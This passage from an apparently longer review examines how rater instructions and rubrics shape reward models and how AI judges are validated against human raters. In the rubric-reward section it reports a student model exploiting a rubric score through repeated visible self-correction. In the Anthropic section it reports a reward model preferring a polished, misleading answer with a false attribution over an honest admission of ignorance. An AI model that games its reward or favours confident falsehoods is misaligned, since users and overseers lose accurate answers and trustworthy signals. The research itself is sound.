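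2. Raters ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer.
3. The first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

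P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices likely.

The reward model is trained on raters' judgments without their instructions, so it learns how raters applied the instructions, along with any habits the instructions didn't mention. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about what one doesn't know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the instruction caused this kind of hedging.

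If a developer used such a model as a judge, it might prefer hedged answers too. New raters with the same instruction would then agree with it, even if the judge's own prompt never mentioned humility. This assumes that the preference carries over from writing to judging, which is a different task, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't use InstructGPT as a judge. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect support, because every AI judge it tested strongly favored model-written answers over human-written ones, but the model-written answers may have been better. The small effect of rubrics on GPT-4 Turbo in the experiment by Murugadoss and colleagues also fits this assumption, although a model could learn what "fluent" means from ordinary text.

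### Three early collections

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, partly based on how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking answers or flagging sensitive text. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement. Written instructions defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and researchers settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Raters put helpfulness first when their choices were used for training, but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

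Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to chat with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two responses, largely letting them decide what "helpful" meant. The researchers selected workers for writing quality, not for agreement. They still gave workers some guidance, including a page of worked examples. In one example, they warned workers never to reward a chatbot for quoting an exact air fare, because it couldn't look up prices.

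Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on two kinds of human judgment (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Some raters chose the best of several responses. Others decided whether a conversation broke one specific rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice." Raters first did five to ten practice tasks, and after each one they saw the correct answer and why an expert chose it.

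| Collection | Instructions for choosing between answers | How researchers selected raters | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Written definitions and priorities | Screening test, including agreement with researchers | 72.6% between raters who produced training data; 77.3% between a separate, unscreened group |
| Anthropic | Mostly the worker's own judgment, with examples available | Quality of writing | About 63% between researchers and workers |
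| Sparrow | Choose the best response, after practice with expert answers | At least 75% on comprehension checks | 67% between raters on the best of three responses; alpha 0.44 |

The figures in this table are not comparable enough to show that detailed instructions produce more agreement. Anthropic's figure compares workers with researchers, while the others compare raters with each other. Sparrow's raters had three options, so they would agree less often by chance. If InstructGPT's raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, their 72.6% agreement is about 0.45 after correcting for chance, nearly the same as Sparrow's alpha of 0.44. The projects also used different raters and chatbots.

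The difficulty of the comparisons alone could explain the gaps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, probably because discussion had given them a common standard.

InstructGPT's unscreened raters are another reason to be cautious about these numbers. They agreed with each other more than the screened raters did, even though screening for agreement with researchers should have made raters more alike. The unscreened raters produced no training data, so they may have compared different answers under different priorities.

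### What the reward models learned

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned only the preferences of particular raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted the new raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had been trained on. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other raters too. But all five groups came from the same instructed team, so the test can't show how much of this was due to preferences people share and how much to OpenAI's guidance.

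Anthropic's reward model was trained only on crowd workers' judgments. On about 320 comparisons, the largest version agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the workers did, presumably because its predictions smoothed out individual workers' inconsistencies, as averaging several raters does. A model can therefore agree with the people who wrote the instructions without being given those instructions.

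A reward model can also learn from raters who don't follow the instructions. On its page of examples, Anthropic warned workers that the chatbot often invented websites and that they should be suspicious of any link. Even so, Bai and colleagues observed that workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected workers to do much fact-checking, and some workers may never have opened the page. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to treat links as a sign of quality. If it were then tested against the same workers' choices, that mistake would count as agreement.

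In a separate test of honesty, the reward model made three confident mistakes, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers gave wrong figures for US presidential elections and attributed them to a search of a government website. Preferring that answer resembles the workers' weakness for fake links, but the workers may not have caused the mistake, because the researchers had written the answer themselves and the reward model had trained only on text written by models.

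### Changing the question raters answer

Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same 1,078 conversations against specific harm rules and against one general rule, which banned any statement that could be considered harmful. Two raters independently applied each rule to each conversation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. Because the conversations were the same, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap, but combining the answers on several specific rules into one verdict may have affected the first figure.

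The specific rules also didn't cover some harms, including some kinds of misinformation, that appeared in at least 19 of the conversations where people tried to make the chatbot break the general rule.

The researchers then trained two classifiers on 70% of the 538 conversations in which people had targeted a specific rule. One read a rule and the conversation and predicted whether raters would find a violation. The other read only the conversation and predicted whether it broke any rule. On the remaining 30%, the classifier that read the rules scored 0.85 and the other scored 0.77. The score is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen rule-breaking conversation above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Giving a model the raters' instructions may therefore help even after it has trained on their judgments, but the two classifiers also differed in design, which could explain part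 of the gap.

Asking separate questions also raised agreement in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Crowd workers agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when asked which answer was more helpful and 66.5% when asked which was safer, but only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained on the separate answers. This suggests that the question put to raters affects the finished model, but the training method also changed, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

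Newer datasets differ in whether they ask raters to follow a standard. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told 3,603 people in five countries to follow their own opinion instead of a rubric. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), three PhD students wrote criteria for each request and used them to compare answers. The project then discarded 15% of the items because the students' preferences conflicted. Discarding these items makes the remaining labels more consistent but also removes cases the criteria didn't settle.

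*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format, when their training data mixed pairs labeled according to opposite preferences. This is a practical reason to prefer one clear standard. But even trained raters following a structured procedure found some pairs too ambiguous to judge.

People aren't fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters compared chatbot answers that could draw on stored information about the user, and chose the one they would rather receive. Ten of them repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Ignoring ties, this is the rate we would expect if each person picked their usual favorite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A judge that always picked those favorites would then match 80% of their choices. The researchers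 tested models only on comparisons where raters had called one answer "much better", which makes the test more reliable but easier.

Ouyang and colleagues called for research on how different instructions affect the data raters produce and the resulting model. A direct test would randomly assign people to different instructions, train a model on each group's choices, and use the models as judges. *AIR* (2025) compared coarse and detailed guidelines for labeling preferences, but the raters were models.

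### Training on rubric scores

Developers can also train a model on an AI judge's rubric scores, without collecting human preferences. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers sorted them into correct and incorrect. GPT-5 then compared the two groups and wrote a rubric with steps to reward, mistakes to penalize and clever methods that earn a bonus.

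One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The rubric rewards multiplying the equations to get 12 and expanding the product into xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and it penalizes forgetting the 2. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, judges whether a student model's solution meets each rubric item and which step the item concerns. The student model gets the reward or penalty for that step, plus a separate reward for a correct final answer.

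To check the judge, two of the researchers graded 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. Their verdicts matched the judge's on 89.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.76. When the researchers and the judge both named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. The study doesn't report how often the two researchers agreed with each other, so there is no human figure to compare with the judge's. The judge's agreement with the researchers was far closer than the agreement on research plans in the study by Goel and colleagues, where the requirements were harder to check.

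The researchers also checked the rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.0% of about 51,600 items to be valid. Two of the researchers judged 100 of those items using the same prompt and agreed with Gemini on 92%. If that sample resembled the full set, Gemini had rejected about two of the 100 items, and calling every item valid would have matched it on 98. At least six of the eight disagreements would then be items that Gemini accepted and the researchers rejected, which may mean that Gemini was too lenient.

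Mathematics has a reference standard because a program can check the final answer. Solutions with correct answers contained 74% of the rubric's recommended steps, compared with 25% for the rest. The rubric scores therefore contain information about quality, which agreement with two people alone could not have shown.

A model can still learn to exploit a rubric during training. When trained with an earlier method that gave each solution a single rubric score, the student model got stuck repeatedly correcting itself in 48% of its attempts at a set of competition problems. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the score rewarding visible checking. Their step-by-step method reduced the figure to 27%.

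They also warn that the rubrics may reflect the ways GPT-5 tends to reason and omit others. Suppose a student model writes a valid proof that the rubric doesn't cover. The judge and a person following the rubric would both mark the recommended steps as missing, and the student would get less reward for that proof. If the student later became a judge, it might grade such proofs too low even without the rubric. The reward for correct answers limits this risk in mathematics, but a rubric for essays would have no such safeguard.

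### Raters who use language models

Some human data may come partly from language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. Its most recent figure is from Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The two figures don't show a trend, because the later one counts only people who admitted using the models.

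Both figures are for writing tasks, and the rate of chatbot use in grading could be quite different. A rater who only has to click on the better answer saves less effort by asking a chatbot, but leaves no text for researchers to examine.

Even a minority of copied grades could noticeably raise measured agreement between human raters and an AI judge. Suppose raters who work alone match the judge 70% of the time, and grades copied from a chatbot match it 90% of the time. If 30% of the grades are copied, measured agreement rises from 70% to 76% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90%). Copied grades in training data would also teach the new model an older model's preferences, labeled as human feedback.

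### Checking a judge against raters who learned the same policy

If a judge learned from raters who followed a grading policy, checking it against those raters mainly tests whether it learned the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 OpenAI study, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who had trained it. Good results show that the model matches their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the developer cares about. Hiding the judge's prompt from raters who had followed the policy wouldn't solve this problem, because they would still remember it.

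New raters are a better test only if they judge by a different standard. A separate group of raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original raters did, which is good evidence that the model didn't just suit a few individuals. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's policy was right, because the new raters came from the same vendors and worked for the same researchers.

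Raters at different organizations may also share a policy without anyone planning it. Ouyang et al. and Glaese et al. adapted the same earlier framework of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Lyu et al. reused another project's guidelines for their raters, with small changes and two added examples. The raters matched the majority of three other raters 67.0% of the time, and the best combination of AI methods reached 69.4% on the same test. That combination has a slight advantage because the researchers used the same human choices to pick the best method for each type of task.

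This kind of check can miss flaws in the policy itself. In an invented example, a policy tells raters to prefer hedged answers, but users would rather have the direct one in 20% of comparisons. If the judge and the instructed raters each follow the policy 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of comparisons. They would agree just as often if the policy always matched what users want, but the judge would then pick the answer users want 90% of the time instead of 74%.

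Raters who had never learned the policy could expose the fault. If they pick the answer users want 85% of the time, they will agree with this judge on about 67% of comparisons, compared with 78% if the policy were perfect. But careless raters could also produce a low figure. Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 crowd workers the codebooks from their political science tasks, and the workers agreed with the researchers less than the language models did. In the invented example, outside raters who were right only 70% of the time would agree with the judge on 66% of comparisons even under a perfect policy. Checking how often the raters agree with each other would help reveal the cause, because the careless raters would agree about 58% of the time and the careful ones about 75%.

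The problem disappears when the policy itself defines the right answer, as with a bank's rule that its chatbot must not recommend investments.

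## Ways to validate a judge without steering the raters

Researchers could measure the effect of shared instructions by varying the raters' instructions and the judge's separately, then comparing both sets of grades with correct answers. No published study appears to have run this experiment in full. Researchers have proposed other ways to validate a judge, but these mostly address different problems and would usually miss a mistake that a shared rubric caused in both sets of grades.

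### The missing experiment

The experiment needs two sets of instructions for the same task, A and B, that differ in substance. For answers to medical questions, A might stress listing every side effect and B might stress giving advice a patient can act on. Each rater would randomly receive A, B or a plain statement of the task, such as "Decide whether this answer is good enough to send to a patient." The judge would grade every answer twice, once with A and once with B, and raters would not see its grades.

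These invented agreement rates cover the raters who received A or B:

| | Judge with A | Judge with B |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters with A** | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| **Raters with B** | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The matching effect is the average agreement when raters and the judge have the same instructions, minus the average when they have different ones:

(0.78 + 0.74) / 2 − (0.70 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.76 − 0.69 = 0.07

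Giving the raters and the judge the same instructions therefore adds seven percentage points of agreement. A study that gave every rater A would have only the first row, where the difference is eight points. That difference could also arise because A is a better prompt for the judge. If raters with B also agreed with the judge 78% of the time when it had A and 70% when it had B, the first row would be the same, but the effect of matching instructions would be zero.

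With pass-or-fail grades, the whole matching effect comes from answers on which the two versions of the judge disagree. If both versions give an answer the same grade, a rater matches both or neither. Suppose the versions disagree on 20% of the answers. The figures in the table then mean that raters with A agree with the judge's A version on 70% of these disputed answers, while raters with B agree with it on 35%. Multiplying the 35-point difference by the share of disputed answers gives the matching effect again, 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07.

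The matching effect can't be larger than the share of disputed answers, which are the ones the judge grades differently under A and B. A and B must therefore differ enough to change the judge's grades, and researchers can check this cheaply by running the judge with both before the raters start. They can then give raters a mix of ordinary answers and extra disputed ones, and correct for the extra disputed answers when they calculate overall agreement.

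### Separating better understanding from shared error

Raters given instructions A might agree more with a judge given the same instructions because A helped them understand the task, or because it led them to make the judge's mistakes. A reference standard can distinguish these explanations. In the next invented example, the judge with A grades 82 of 100 answers correctly.

| Raters' instructions | Rater right | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
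|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 80 | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| A, if it improves understanding | 94 | 77 | 1 | 78 |
| A, if it spreads the judge's mistakes | 80 | 70 | 8 | 78 |

Agreement rises by eight points in both cases. In the first, raters correct most of their own mistakes. In the second, they are no more accurate than raters with the plain statement, but they make eight of the judge's 18 mistakes instead of four. Real instructions would probably have both effects to some degree, so researchers should report accuracy and the number of shared mistakes separately.

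The plain-statement group can also help reveal a fault that A and B share, which the matching effect can't detect. If neither set of instructions mentions drug interactions, both versions of the judge may pass the same dangerous answers, but raters who have read neither set may fail them. These raters may also disagree with the judge because they understood the task differently, so this comparison also needs the reference standard.

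For a task without correct answers, such as the earlier condolence message, researchers could measure the matching effect but not tell whether it was good or bad.

### Studies that come close

Li, Papay and Klinger crossed people's prompts with models' prompts and found a very small matching effect, but their prompts were short and their tasks had no reference standard.

Lyu and colleagues tested one row of the crossed table. Their raters all had the same guidelines and examples, while a Llama 3.1 70B judge received four different prompts. The judge agreed with the raters most when its prompt used their guidelines and examples, and less when the examples were changed or removed or the whole prompt was replaced. They reasonably advise researchers to keep the two sets of instructions consistent, but the raters' text may just have been the best of the four prompts. A second group of raters with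 different guidelines would have shown whether the match itself mattered.

Nakamura and colleagues also kept the human labels fixed and tried 64 versions of the models' prompt. Explicit classification rules were associated with about three percentage points more agreement with people, and standardized label wording with less than two. These results show how prompts affect models, but not whether the same rules would change how people label.

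Subasic and colleagues gave people and model judges the same reworded prompts. The versions were meant to be equivalent, so any matching effect would probably have been too small to detect.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its members does. Their test has five steps:

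1. At least three people grade a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge grades the same items.
2. The researchers set one rater aside. For each item, they calculate what share of the remaining raters the judge matches, and what share the excluded rater matches.
3. They count the items on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded rater, and the items on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
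4. They test whether the judge's share of items is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. They repeat this for every rater and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The comparison is fair in one important way, because the judge and the excluded rater have the same target. The allowance, ε, is meant to favor the judge because it is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained non-experts, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

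Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge does better than the excluded rater on 12, the rater does better on 20, and they tie on 68. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 80% and the rater 88%. With ε at 0.2, the allowance for experts, the judge has to beat 68%, and it does so significantly. With ε at 0.1, the allowance for crowd workers, it has to beat 78%, and 80% isn't far enough above that. The same judge could replace an expert but not a crowd worker. Calderon and colleagues defend the larger allowance because experts cost more and grade more reliably, but the choice of ε can change the result. When they varied ε for four judges, nearly all of them passed on nearly every data set with ε above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one with ε below 0.05.

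On nine of the ten data sets, at least one of the six models passed the test as a judge. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the 2023 evidence that AI judges could stand in for people. However, the MT-Bench sample had only 120 comparisons, and a small sample makes the test harder to pass.

### Why the replacement test misses shared error

The test can't detect errors the raters share, because the other raters are its only standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when graders choose among categories, a judge that always gives the raters' majority vote gets a perfect score, even when the majority is wrong.

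In fact, a more accurate judge can fail where a less accurate one passes. Suppose a faulty rubric makes all three raters give the same wrong grade to ten of 100 items. One judge repeats the error, while another gets those ten items right and otherwise grades identically. In this invented example, the figures are the same whichever rater the researchers exclude:

| | Judge closer to other raters | Excluded rater closer | Tied | Result with ε at 0.1 |
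|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that repeats the error | 10 | 10 | 80 | Pass |
| Judge that avoids the error | 10 | 20 | 70 | Fail |

The second judge loses ten ties because it is right when the raters are wrong.

Calderon and colleagues checked their test with simulated graders and found that it identified judges that were better than the raters. But each simulated grader made mistakes independently, by sometimes replacing the correct label with a random one, so the simulations never included a mistake that several graders made for the same reason. In the experiments with real data, the judges' prompts followed the human guidelines where possible, so we can't tell from those results how much sharing the guidelines helped judges pass.

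A judge can also pass because it shares the raters' grading habits. In one data set, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B gave similarly generous scores and passed on factual consistency, even though its scores across all the qualities in the data set correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test for cases where one grade is this common.

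They also describe two variants that could expose a faulty rubric. If correct answers exist, researchers can compare the judge and the raters with those answers and set ε to zero. If there is one trusted expert, researchers can compare the judge and less expert raters with that expert's grades. The expert should not have read the judge's rubric, because the rubric's mistakes could then become part of the standard.

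### Letting raters mark every reasonable grade

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every reasonable grade instead of just one. This addresses a different way that validation can lead to choosing the wrong judge.

In the earlier example of 100 comments, a rater and a judge agreed on at most 70 because the rater called the 30 borderline ones "not toxic" and the judge called them "toxic". Suppose a second judge rates all 30 as clearly harmless and makes ten mistakes on the other 70. It agrees with the rater on 90 comments, so a developer who compared single answers would choose it. But the first judge could assess all 100 comments as the rater does and differ only in which label it gives borderline ones. With the second judge, a developer who wants to block anything that people could reasonably call toxic would let all 30 borderline comments through.

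An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), uses a number, β, to describe how graders handle such cases. β is the probability that a grader who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. If a rater calls 60 comments "not toxic" but would have accepted "toxic" for 30 of them, β is 0.5.

The judges' estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 when they graded whether summaries were fluent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries people would accept as fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one measure based on single answers. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. This analysis assumed that people's single answers included everything they considered reasonable, so the ranking was wrong because of how the judges handled borderline cases.

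Developers don't have to collect every reasonable grade for every item. In the experiments, 100 pairs of ratings, each with a single grade and a full set of reasonable grades, worked almost as well as collecting the full set for every item. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that marking every reasonable grade may take raters more effort, and their method doesn't cover continuous scales.

Collecting sets of reasonable grades would also make the crossed experiment more informative. If raters with A consider the same grades reasonable as raters with B but choose different ones, the instructions have changed how they settle doubtful cases. If the sets differ, the instructions have changed which grades raters think are acceptable. However, a faulty rubric can lead both raters and the judge to reject a correct grade as unreasonable, so this method doesn't replace a reference standard.

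### Having people write the criteria

Dietz objects to both of the usual ways of involving people in judging. In the first, a person reviews the AI judge's grades and corrects them. She expects reviewers to approve these grades uncritically, as with criteria that a model has proposed, especially when they are short of time. If the system sends them only the grades in which the judge has low confidence, they also never see its high-confidence mistakes. A related essay, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, adds that developers often feed the corrections back into the judge as examples, so the judge learns from grades it has already influenced.

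Schroeder and colleagues found a large rise in overlap when they showed raters GPT-4's labels, which supports this objection, as does the smaller experiment by Choi and colleagues. But the effect isn't always large. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts and agreed with 70–80% of them. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they decided to show the labels for another 160 texts. This is weak evidence that showing labels is safe, because the test used only two people and there is no exact figure for the fall, but it helps explain why researchers do it.

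In the second approach, people grade without seeing the judge's output. Dietz accepts that this prevents anchoring, but argues that grading a long answer against a complex rubric is too hard to do reliably without help, because experts get tired, miss details and apply standards inconsistently. Dietz also cites Shankar and colleagues (2024), who found that people revise their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the answers they happen to see. The 12 unaided experts in the *EduPanel* study, for example, all missed an error about DNA.

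Unreliable grading is easier to detect than anchoring, where raters follow the judge's grade. A second independent rater can show how inconsistent people are, but if both raters have seen the judge's grade, they may agree only because they both followed it. Anchoring also makes a judge look better, while raters' random mistakes usually make it look worse. Independent grading therefore seems the better choice for validation, even if it needs more raters or simpler questions.

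Dietz's alternative is the tool described earlier, in which experts write the requirements and the judge only checks for them. Experts mark each requirement, or "nugget", as essential, desirable or something to avoid. In her example, an expert reads about the avocado trade in Mexico and notes that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. A model turns the note into a question about how rising demand contributed to crime. The judge then looks for the answer in each system's response, grades the match and quotes the relevant passage.

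This makes disagreements easier to investigate, because a developer who disputes a score can see which requirement caused it and read the quoted passage. It also makes much of the grading more clerical, and people and judges have tended to agree on that kind of work.

However, experts find the nuggets partly by reading the systems' answers, so they could easily overlook a point that every system missed. Dietz recommends showing the answers in random order with the systems' names hidden, which prevents favoritism but doesn't solve this problem. Experts can also write their own notes, but they would have to think of the missing point themselves.

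The final step has another weakness. Experts check whether the ranking of systems fits their own judgment, and they can adjust how much each type of nugget counts. If they keep adjusting until the ranking looks right, their agreement with it no longer tests the judge. Dietz reports no test with users, but researchers could randomly assign experts to use the tool or grade independently, then compare each group's results with a reference standard that neither group had seen.

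### What to report about raters' instructions

Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report the raters' guidelines, training and expertise, and how well the raters agree with one another. Anyone reading a judge's validation also needs to know what the raters and the judge had in common.

| What the paper should report | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| The full text that raters saw, beside the judge's prompt | Raters and the judge answered different questions, or both followed the same mistaken criterion |
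| Who wrote the rubric, and whether a model helped | The rubric describes the judge's own preferences |
| Which items the researchers used to revise the instructions | They measured agreement on items they had already fitted the prompt to |
| Who scored the examples, and how they chose them | Raters and the judge learned one developer's taste |
| What raters saw of the judge's output, and when | Raters followed the judge's grades or reasons |
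| The answer options, and any rule for doubtful cases | Agreement came from a convention for recording uncertain grades |
| Whether raters had learned the grading policy before | Hiding the judge's prompt did not make the raters independent |
| Agreement between raters on the same items as the judge | The judge looked good because the raters were weak or their items were harder |
| How the researchers checked for chatbot use | Some "human" grades came from a language model |
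| Accuracy on items with independent answers, including how often rater and judge were both wrong | Agreement rose because of shared error |
| Results from some raters with only a plain statement of the task | The rubric hid an objection that people would otherwise have raised |

Most of these details take almost no effort to publish because the researchers already have them. The last two require extra work, but even a small sample can be useful. A developer with 1,000 answers could give 50 to a few raters with only the plain statement and ask them to explain every failing grade. If several raters independently object to something that isn't in the rubric, the developer has found a possible fault that agreement under the rubric would not have revealed.
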